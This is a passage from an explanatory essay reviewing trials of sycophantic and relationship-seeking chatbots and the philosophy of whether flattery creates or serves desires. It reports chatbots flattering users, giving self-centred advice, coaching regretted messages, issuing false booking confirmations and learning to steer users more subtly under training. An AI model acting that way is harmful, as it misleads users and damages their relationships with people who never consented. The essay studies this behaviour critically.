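Another result is harder to reconcile with the better-fit explanation. People with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. Here, both groups were rating the same kind of thing. A chatbot that only met an existing desire for sympathy should not have changed how satisfied people were with those interactions.

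The sycophantic group spent about as much time with other people as the neutral group and felt about as well understood by them, but they may have started comparing those people with the chatbot. The neutral group felt better understood by other people than by their chatbot, by 0.56 points, while in the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13 points. This narrowing statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. A user's friends may understand him as well as they ever did, but he may enjoy their company less now that he can compare it with the chatbot's. If he therefore values an evening with them less than he otherwise would, the chatbot has shaped what he wants.

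Acting on the chatbot's advice may also explain the difference. The sycophantic chatbot's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others, and participants were more inclined to act on it. Someone who followed advice to refuse a friend's request may have had a worse week with that friend and reported it accurately. The difference is also small, and Ibrahim and colleagues listed the measure in advance as exploratory, so other researchers should try to repeat the result before anyone relies on it.

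False beliefs about other people don't seem to be the cause. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, those who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person detectably more than those who used a neutral one. In the three-week trial, the sycophantic group was more certain of its views than the challenging group, but not detectably more than the neutral group. Cheng and colleagues found much larger effects on how convinced people were that they were in the right, but they had no neutral group.

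If flattery works by exploiting a weakness, its effects might be concentrated in people who have that weakness. Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether the main effects were larger for people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or more prior trust in AI advice, and detected no differences. But these traits are only guesses at who is susceptible, and a trial needs far more people to compare subgroups than to detect an average effect. If 2% of users were highly susceptible, as in one of Williams and colleagues' simulations, a group of about 340 would contain about seven of them.

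Dropout can't explain much in this trial, because about 84% of the people with chatbots completed all 12 sessions and dropout rates didn't differ detectably between the groups. The chatbots also couldn't have gradually learned how to please each user, because they lacked memory. But the trial can't distinguish people who acquired a taste for the sycophantic chatbot from people who discovered that it suited them.

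### Liking and wanting

In a four-week trial of relationship-seeking chatbots, Kirk and colleagues tested whether people could come to want a chatbot more while enjoying it less. Wanting and liking usually rise and fall together, but psychologists studying addiction have described people who pursue drugs or gambling more and more while enjoying them less.

The researchers altered a Llama model with a steering vector, a list of numbers that they added to or subtracted from the model's internal activity. Adding the vector made the model warmer and more personal, with humour, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. They used five settings, from strongly relationship-avoiding to strongly relationship-seeking, to study the strength of the treatment as well as its direction. Participants couldn't easily undo the treatment by asking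 the chatbot to change its manner.

The trial enrolled 2,028 British adults, who talked to their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. It also randomised whether they discussed personal matters or government policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

After each conversation, people rated the chatbot on 100-point scales. In the first session, they found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to four points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points a session, while people slowly came to like the relationship-avoiding ones more. They rated both about equally helpful throughout.

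Signs of wanting moved in the opposite direction. Each week, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had ended. Sadness rose in every group, and faster with the warmer versions, though most of the increase came in the final week, when people were about to lose their chatbot. At the end of the study, participants rated how likely they were to seek AI companionship again. People who had used the relationship-seeking versions scored 5.83 points higher than those who had used the relationship-avoiding ones, after adjustment for their answers at the start.

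The companionship question avoids the main weakness of Ibrahim and colleagues' advice measure. Everyone answered it before and after the trial, and it was about AI companionship in general, so no group was just rating its own chatbot. About 91% of those who began the conversations reached the last session, with no detected difference between groups.

It is harder to say whether the participants had acquired a new desire. If they had only discovered a source of something they had always wanted, it is not obvious why they enjoyed it less each week. The decline could be novelty wearing off, as it does with almost anything. Even in the last week, the warm versions were more engaging than the cold ones, so people who had used the warm versions had better reason to expect AI company to be pleasant. Some of the 5.83-point difference between the warm and cold versions may also have come from the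 cold ones putting people off.

The relationship-seeking versions also changed users' beliefs. People who used them placed their chatbot 14 points closer to "friend" on a scale from tool to friend, and were more likely, by about five points, to believe that AI systems are actually conscious. Someone who suspects a chatbot has feelings has a new reason to seek its company, even if he wants the same things from company as before. The trial didn't test this by correcting users' beliefs.

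A second group, of 1,506 people, had a single session and answered the companionship question a month later. Which version they had used made no detectable difference to their answers. This could mean that only repeated use changes what people want. But the daily users answered at the end of their last session, while the others had gone a month without the chatbot, so an effect that fades within a month would produce the same pattern. Kirk and colleagues also didn't randomly assign people to one session or many.

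### How to read the 23%

Kirk and colleagues estimated how each participant's liking and wanting changed over time, using the weekly sadness rating to represent wanting. In 23% of participants, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers call a signal of dependency forming.

The figure can easily mislead because the classification used only the direction of each trend, so someone whose liking fell by a fraction of a point counts the same as someone who came to find the chatbot tedious. Sadness at the end of a daily routine may also have little to do with the chatbot's manner.

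More importantly, the 23% includes people who used the cold versions. The researchers estimate that the warm, relationship-seeking versions produced one additional case for every 23 users, which implies a rate of roughly 25% with the warm versions and 21% with the cold ones. So most of the people who showed the pattern would probably have shown it anyway. The effect was larger for people who discussed personal matters with a warm version, with one additional case for every 11 users compared with people who discussed policy with a cold version.

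The trial's one test of behaviour gave a less clear result. At the end, participants learned that the servers would shut down and could spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot. Although 44% did so, the overall rates for warm and cold versions did not differ detectably, partly because many people said goodbye even to the coldest version.

Attachment and the wish for future companionship were highest with the moderately relationship-seeking version of the chatbot, and the most intense version put some people off. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* proposes a similar "bliss point" for validation.

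The groups differed, though, in how relationship-seeking their chatbot was, which is broader than flattery. On a test of sycophancy, the steered model's score rose from 36.9% at a strongly cold setting to 88.6% at a strongly warm one, both somewhat beyond the range that participants in the main trial encountered. People with the warm versions therefore probably received more flattery, along with more jokes and simulated feelings. The trial can't show which of these made them want AI companionship.

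### Five minutes with an AI or a stranger

In two experiments with the same design, Shi and colleagues asked participants to describe a recent emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other for five minutes, regardless of their preference. The AI and the human listener had the same instructions to be supportive and empathetic.

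The final analysis covered 944 people. After their conversations, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger.

Judging by the group sizes in the paper, most of the gap in preference for AI between the two groups seems to have come from people who had expected to prefer an AI and changed their minds after talking to a human. Among those who talked to a stranger, the share preferring AI fell from about 62% to 45.5%. Among those who talked to an AI, about 68% had wanted one beforehand, and that share hardly rose. The comparison is rough because the wording of the question changed slightly between the two times it was asked.

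Changed beliefs could explain these results. Talking to a stranger raised people's ratings of how non-judgemental a stranger would be by 1.23 points on a seven-point scale. Talking to an AI raised their ratings of its emotional support by 1.07 points. People who had originally asked for a human came to rate the AI's support as highly as people who had wanted an AI did at the start. Participants were learning what each kind of listener was like, which could have changed their choices without changing what they wanted from a listener.

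The researchers also excluded more people from the human condition (about 23%, counting listeners as well as speakers) than from the AI condition (11%), because of dropouts, technical problems or very short chats. They report that including everyone who had a conversation made little difference to the results.

### A month of personal conversations

The same paper reports a 28-day trial with OpenAI in which people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Each person was randomly assigned personal prompts, non-personal prompts or no set topic. Before and after the trial, they said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and they could select both a chatbot and a human. Among the 981 people in the analysis, the share who selected a chatbot rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who selected a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%.

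The increase depended on what people had been talking about:

| Assigned topic | Chose a chatbot before | Chose a chatbot after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

No group went without AI, so other events that month could partly explain the overall rise. The comparison between randomly assigned topics is more convincing. People assigned to have personal conversations with ChatGPT became more willing to confide in it over the month, while those assigned other topics did not.

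That is good evidence of state dependence, but users could have either acquired a new taste or discovered that the chatbot offered something they already wanted. Someone who has never told a chatbot about a divorce can't know how it will respond, and won't find out by asking it for facts for a month.

The analysis included only 981 (39%) of the 2,539 people who enrolled. Many of the others had missed daily tasks or hadn't completed the first or last survey. The rise can't be due only to people dropping out, because the same 981 people answered both surveys. But people who disliked confiding in ChatGPT may have been more likely to quit, and the average change might have been smaller if they had stayed.

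The two groups' figures from before the trial are another reason for caution. They were 31.6% and 20.2%, a gap that would rarely arise by chance between random groups of about 330 people, so the exclusions may have left different kinds of people in each group. Shi and colleagues adjusted for each person's initial preference, which helps but wouldn't remove every difference between the groups.

In the trial, people whose feelings ChatGPT validated more often were more likely to choose a chatbot at the end, even after adjustment for their initial preference and assigned topic. An increase of one standard deviation in validation was associated with nearly double the odds. However, people who shared more of their problems also moved further towards AI, and sharing problems invites validation, so something about the users, rather than the validation, could explain the shift. Validating feelings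 is also not always sycophantic. A chatbot could tell the man that anyone would be hurt by what his sister said and still advise him to ring her.

Shi and colleagues used data from a trial on which Fang and colleagues had published other results in 2025. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarises those earlier results as no significant effect of the assigned conditions, although people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent. Shi and colleagues found their effect in a different outcome, one of seven situations that the survey asked about. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026), an article by members of the same team, cites the trial as the most direct evidence for path dependence, in which earlier choices make similar later choices more likely. All three publications draw on one set of participants, so they shouldn't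 count as independent evidence.

### Taking AI away

Researchers can also study the effect of past use by interrupting it, as Allcott and colleagues did with social media. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, with a browser extension blocking 36 services.

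The evidence on whether the longer break reduced later use is mixed. Two weeks after the break, people in the two-week group reported spending 0.43 standard deviations less time on AI than people in the one-day group. But among the 326 participants who shared their ChatGPT records, recorded use did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants may have overestimated how much they had cut down, or the smaller sample may have been too small to detect a real difference.

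During the break, the two-week group interacted with more people in person and became slightly less lonely than the one-day group. Some said they asked relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from AI. This suggests that they had used AI because it was convenient and were still willing to turn to people.

The man's case may be different, because these participants mainly used ChatGPT for practical tasks. Only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Dropout also differed between the groups. At the end of the break, 86% of the two-week group completed the survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group.

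There is little evidence on use over longer periods. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) followed up 114 people a year after a five-week experiment. During the experiment, daily social and emotional conversations had increased people's attachment to AI but not the dependence they reported. A year later, those who had expressed stronger motives for using AI, such as escape or company, had more trouble controlling their use, especially if they used it to manage their feelings.

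That is what we would expect if chatbots exploit existing desires. But the follow-up didn't compare randomly assigned treatments, and Suh and colleagues used motives people reported after the five-week experiment, when AI use might already have influenced those motives.

### Comparing the trials

The main trials have complementary strengths and weaknesses.

| | Ibrahim and colleagues | Kirk and colleagues | Shi and colleagues (28 days) |
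|---|---|---|---|
| What differed between groups | Flattery | Relationship-seeking | Topic |
| What people were asked about | Advice from their own chatbot or from close others | AI companionship in general | A chatbot or a human for personal issues |
| Same question before and after | No | Yes | Yes |

The combined results of these trials can't show that flattery changes what people want. In the trial that isolated flattery, each group answered questions about a different chatbot. Other trials used the same question for everyone but didn't isolate flattery.

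In both Kirk and colleagues' trial and the one with OpenAI, however, being assigned at random to personal conversations made people more inclined to turn to AI later. In Kirk's trial, those who discussed personal matters rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship 7.5 points higher than those who discussed policy. The trials took place in different countries with different models, so it seems fairly likely that confiding in a chatbot makes people more willing to do so again. If the man had begun by asking for help with a spreadsheet, he might never have come to prefer the chatbot to his friends.

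All these results rest mostly on what people said they would do. Nobody followed participants to see whom they confided in afterwards. The review *Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out that controlled trials of chatbots typically last only weeks. Trials that short would miss a taste that takes six months to develop, or a recovery after people lost interest.

There is less evidence that people's taste for flattery itself grew. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, people's mood after talking to their chatbots stayed flat or declined slightly over the three weeks, and in Kirk and colleagues' trial, participants found the warm chatbots less engaging over time. But people can want something more while enjoying it less, so these ratings don't show whether they would have chosen flattery more often.

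*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* measured demand more directly, by asking participants after each conversation whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later task. Participants knew that their answer might count. About 65% wanted the same one. This share was 1.5 percentage points lower when the chatbot was made more sycophantic, a difference that could easily be chance, while using a newer model raised it by about five points. But the experiment took only about an hour, so it couldn't show whether weeks of flattery would change the answer. No published trial appears to have offered people this kind of choice both before and after weeks of using a flattering or neutral chatbot.

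## What turns on the answer for users and for the design of chatbots

Companies have to decide how to train chatbots before anyone knows whether flattery changes what people want. A chatbot can wrong people even if it only serves desires they already have, and people may be glad of some changes it makes to their desires. Changing desires is therefore not always worse than serving existing ones, although it is natural to assume that it is.

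### Serving a desire the person rejects

Suppose a woman who is trying to give up gambling tells a chatbot that she feels lucky, and it encourages her. She already wanted to gamble, so the chatbot hasn't changed what she wants. But she also wants to stop, so her desire to gamble is a poor defence of the chatbot's encouragement.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave an account of such conflicts in a 1971 essay, summarised in course notes from Pomona College. He distinguishes first-order desires, which are desires to do something, from second-order desires, which are desires to have a certain desire. He describes three drug addicts who all want the drug. Only one takes it against his own will, because he wishes he didn't want it. Another is delighted to want it, and the third has never considered the matter.

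Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, added that merely having a desire gives a person no reason to satisfy it. It gives him "a problem": whether to accept the desire as his own or reject it. If he accepts it, it gets a place among his priorities, perhaps a low one; otherwise it gets none. Frankfurt imagines a father with a sudden impulse to kill the son he loves. He thinks it would be absurd to say that the father has a weak reason to do it and stronger reasons not to.

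Some philosophers hold that every desire gives at least a weak reason to satisfy it. They can still condemn the chatbot that encouraged the gambler, because she had much stronger reasons to stop. On either view, a user's thumbs up is not enough to justify a reply. If the man who quarrelled with his sister sees his craving for vindication as a fault he is trying to outgrow, a chatbot that indulges the craving works against him even if it never makes the craving stronger.

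### Creating the desire that one serves

Economists in the mid-twentieth century argued about whether it matters that a seller created the want it satisfies. John Kenneth Galbraith (1958), in *The Dependence Effect*, attacked the idea that rich societies urgently need more goods because consumers want them. He argued that a person's wants are urgent only if they are "original with himself". He imagined a man whom demons fill each morning with a passion for silk shirts or kitchenware. The man would have good reason to look for those goods, but if he had cultivated the demons himself, and trying to satisfy them only stirred them up, he might wonder whether he needed more goods or fewer demons.

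Galbraith objected to defending production by pointing to wants that production had created, though he didn't mind if wants had strange or even immoral origins. He compared such a defense to raising money for more hospital beds without noticing that the town doctor was running people over to keep the beds full.

In the earlier example of a user who values both candour and praise, the flattering chatbot earned more approval than the candid one only because it had changed the user's tastes. By Galbraith's reasoning, the company can't defend the flattering chatbot by citing that extra approval as evidence that it was meeting a need.

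Friedrich Hayek replied in *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961). He thought our innate wants are probably only for food, shelter and sex, and that we learn the rest by seeing what other people enjoy. For example, nobody wanted novels before novels existed. Schools try to give pupils a taste for literature, and even employ writers to help, but this doesn't make the taste worthless.

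Hayek conceded that Galbraith would have a point if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want. He thought this impossible because rival producers pull people in different directions. He argued that even someone who heard from only one producer would soon be influenced far more by the example of other people.

These protections may be weaker for chatbots. An advertisement in the 1950s gave everyone the same message, whereas a chatbot talks to one person in private and can adapt to his reactions. If the man confides in it instead of his friends, he also sees less of how other people handle their quarrels. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial, though, people who used the flattering chatbot spent about as much time with others as people who used the neutral one. There is also no evidence that any company can control what its users want.

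Hayek seems right that a taste can be worth having even if its supplier produced it. Kanwal and Tran give further examples, including moral education, which since Aristotle has aimed to train desires through habit, and public health campaigns that try to make people want to stop smoking. Galbraith's point about evidence still holds, though. If a chatbot has given the man a taste for its company, that taste might be good for him, but we can't tell from the number of hours he spends with it.

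### Endorsement as a separate test

A better test of whether a chatbot has treated someone well is whether they would approve of the resulting desire, and of how it arose, if they knew the relevant facts and had some distance from the conversation. A gambler might reject a desire she has had for years, while a pupil might endorse a love of poetry that her teacher instilled last term.

Frankfurt would leave out the part about how the desire arose. He holds that people take responsibility for a desire by identifying with it now, whether or not they caused it. But the influence that produced someone's desires can also produce his judgement of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) reports this objection and notes that adding a further level of approval raises the same doubt about that level. Philosophers such as John Christman and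 Alfred Mele therefore also consider a person's history, though according to the entry this probably doesn't avoid every problem.

A test of a desire's history shouldn't require people to be the ultimate source of their own desires, because then nobody would be autonomous, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* points out. It is enough that people can assess their desires critically. So the man could ask himself how he would feel if he learned that the chatbot took his side because earlier users had rewarded agreement. He might well feel cheated, whereas the pupil probably wouldn't mind learning that her teacher had picked the poems to win her over.

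This question is also a rough test for manipulation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many ethicists consider manipulation harmful in itself because manipulated people don't control their own behaviour, but researchers disagree about how to distinguish it from legitimate influence.

The user also needs distance from the conversation, because his agreement at the time is weak evidence that a decision reflects what he wants. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) describes how a warm tone, the order of the options and gentle repetition can make a decision feel like the user's own, even if the chatbot has said nothing false. Even his later approval may be unreliable because, as noted earlier, the chatbot may have changed the preferences he judges by.

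### What people regret

Researchers can't observe what a fully informed user would endorse, but they can look for regret. Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. About one in 5,500 (0.018%) showed signs that the user had acted against their own values. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write. Many regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me".

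These people disowned what they had done, much as Frankfurt's unwilling addict does. But it isn't clear that the chatbot exploited a craving or gave them a new desire. They had let it choose their words, which turned out not to be what they wanted to say.

Signs that users had adopted false beliefs were more common, at 0.048% of conversations, or about one in 2,100. Some of these users ended relationships or sent confrontational messages as a result. Most expressed no regret, because they still held those beliefs. If researchers had asked whether they approved of the chatbot's influence, many would presumably have said yes, which is consistent with the above-average ratings for such conversations. The test therefore has to be whether users would approve if they knew the facts.

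These figures probably understate the harm, because the method could detect regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation. Users who feel regret months later are unlikely to return to the old chat to say so. The figures are also imprecise, because a language model classified the conversations and sometimes made mistakes.

Sharma and colleagues also found that about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of distorting someone's beliefs, values or actions. In conversations where Claude acted as a moral judge, users had nearly always asked for a verdict. The researchers acknowledge that high ratings for such conversations may reflect a lasting human desire to defer to others. Patients defer to doctors with good reason, but deferring becomes harmful when it leads people to act in ways that don't fit their values.

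A more direct way to study endorsement is to ask people to rate the same conversation twice. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eight people a browser extension, BITE, for two weeks. It prompted them to rate a chatbot conversation straight afterwards, and again when they received an email that seemed related to the conversation. For instance, someone who had asked for travel advice might rate the conversation again when a booking confirmation arrived.

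BITE recorded 182 conversations, and participants rated 71 of them a second time, on average 44 hours after the first. Trust ratings fell for 32 conversations and rose for 8. Ratings for relevance, accuracy and clarity also fell more often than they rose, but only the change in trust was statistically significant (*p* = 0.045). Because the researchers tested five qualities, there was roughly a one in five chance of getting at least one such result by luck alone.

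The participants' explanations suggest that they had mostly learned something new about the answers. One woman had relied on ChatGPT when she confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy, then found out the policy was no longer in force. She presumably still wanted the same things from an answer. Another participant said the study's repeated questions had made her notice how affirming the chatbot was, and she concluded that she "shouldn't take every feedback too high". That is closer to having second thoughts about flattery, but the study itself had prompted them.

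Homework accounted for 69% of the recorded conversations, and few concerned relationships. Hindsight may also have affected the later ratings. The study shows that developers could collect delayed ratings in everyday use and gives some reason to expect them to be less favourable, but it reveals little about how people come to see flattery.

### Matching the remedy to the diagnosis

The right remedy depends on what flattery does, and a remedy that suits one explanation can fail or backfire under another.

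| What flattery does | Remedy | What happens if the diagnosis is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Serves desires that stay the same | Rely on later, more considered ratings, and discount approval of harmful replies | If users are changing, later ratings can reward the change |
| Changes desires | Measure the shift against an unexposed group, and limit it | If desires are fixed, there is no shift to limit and the harm continues |
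| Changes beliefs | Supply the missing facts and the other side of the story | If users simply like praise, they will still want it afterwards |
| Helps people form a preference they didn't have | Raise considerations on more than one side, and keep options open | If users already have a settled and sensible wish, this delays them |

If desires are fixed, the problem is which approval developers use to train the chatbot. A developer could ask the man a week after the quarrel whether the reply had helped, and train on that answer instead of his thumbs up. Sharma and colleagues recommend research into training on such long-term outcomes. A developer could also ignore approval of replies that a separate check finds harmful, although Williams and colleagues found that this sometimes led a chatbot to steer users more subtly.

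*Learning through Discernment* (2026) suggests that systems could learn from what users do instead of what they say. People may be polite about bad advice, but they don't buy the product it recommends. A returned item or a cancelled booking can also reveal a fault that the customer couldn't see at first. This should work well against the false booking confirmations in Williams and colleagues' experiment, because a traveller with no seat will complain. It would work badly against flattery, because a compliment doesn't lead to a return or a cancellation, and the man's nightly visits would look like success.

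If flattery changes desires, waiting longer to collect ratings could make the problem worse, because by then users may be glad the chatbot changed them. The developer would instead need to penalise the chatbot in training when it moves users' desires away from a shift considered safe, as Carroll and colleagues did in their simulations. To find out whether desires were shifting, the developer could keep a random group of users on a less flattering version for several months and regularly offer everyone the same choice between the two versions. Even a group large enough to reveal a small shift would be a tiny share of a big service's users. A group that used no chatbot would be harder to maintain, because a company can't stop people from using a rival's.

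If flattery changes beliefs, users need information about the situation they are asking about. Warnings about the chatbot had no detectable effect on how right people thought they were, and *Situating Vulnerability* also argues that disclosure alone is not enough. The chatbot doesn't know the sister's side, but it can say that it has heard only one account, ask the man what she would say about that evening, and remind him of anything he has mentioned that counts against him.

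### What helps on every reading

Some remedies make sense whichever explanation is right. For example, a chatbot can sympathize with the man and still bring up the sister's point of view. If his craving for vindication doesn't change, he gets better advice. If the craving grows when fed, the chatbot feeds it less. If his beliefs are the problem, he gets evidence he was missing.

Chatbots could also be slower to help with steps that are hard to undo. If the man asks at midnight for a final message to his sister, the chatbot could offer to write it and suggest that he reread it in the morning before sending it. The regret that Sharma and colleagues found over drafted messages supports this, and the man loses only a few hours if he still wants to send it.

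Before releasing a new version, developers could test it separately on conversations with people who seem susceptible, since harm to two users in a hundred barely changes an average. They could also follow up with people who stop using the chatbot, since current users' ratings don't include their views.

If only one company took these measures, it might lose users to its rivals, since a small majority of participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment chose the sycophantic style.

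Users can do some of this themselves. On a calm day, the man could instruct the chatbot to ask for his sister's side whenever he complains about her, much as people in Allcott and colleagues' experiment set limits on their apps in advance. If he suspects that he has acquired a taste for the chatbot's company, he could stop using it for a month and see whether he still prefers it to his friends. If he wonders whether his view of the quarrel is fair, he could describe the quarrel to someone who knows his sister.

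### The charge of paternalism

All these remedies can look like paternalism, which means interfering with people for their own good. Using later ratings gives the man's judgement next week priority over his judgement tonight. A limit on how far his tastes may move depends on a baseline that a developer chose. Correcting him assumes that the chatbot has information he lacks. Hayek made a similar complaint about Galbraith's theory, which he saw as an excuse for forcing people to spend their income on purposes Galbraith approved of. Sharma and colleagues warn that a chatbot which replaces a user's value judgements with its own risks disempowering him, even if it is meant to help.

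Companies can't avoid choosing which of their users' wishes to serve. Meta's researchers made such a choice when they decided how much weight to give hearts in training. But the lack of a neutral option doesn't show that any particular choice respects users.

A more helpful question is how much each remedy leaves to the user. If the chatbot tells the man that it has heard only one side, he can still do as he likes. An instruction he wrote on a calm day enforces his own view of his desires, as when a smoker asks a friend to refuse him cigarettes. Delayed ratings also come from users, but not only from him.

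Limits on how much a chatbot can change users' preferences are harder to defend in this way, because users can't see them and some people want to change. A woman who asks a chatbot to help her learn to love running has consented to the change, and a limit would get in her way. Developers could tell users about such limits and let them make exceptions for changes they want.

The objection is still serious when someone knows that his chatbot flatters him, has thought about it soberly and still wants it to. Frankfurt held that the willing addict takes the drug of his own free will. If such a user wants praise for his poems, refusing him would be paternalistic, and the praise seems to wrong no one. But if he wants to hear that he was right to cut off his sister, his consent covers only the harm to himself. The flattery will also harm her, and she has not agreed to it.
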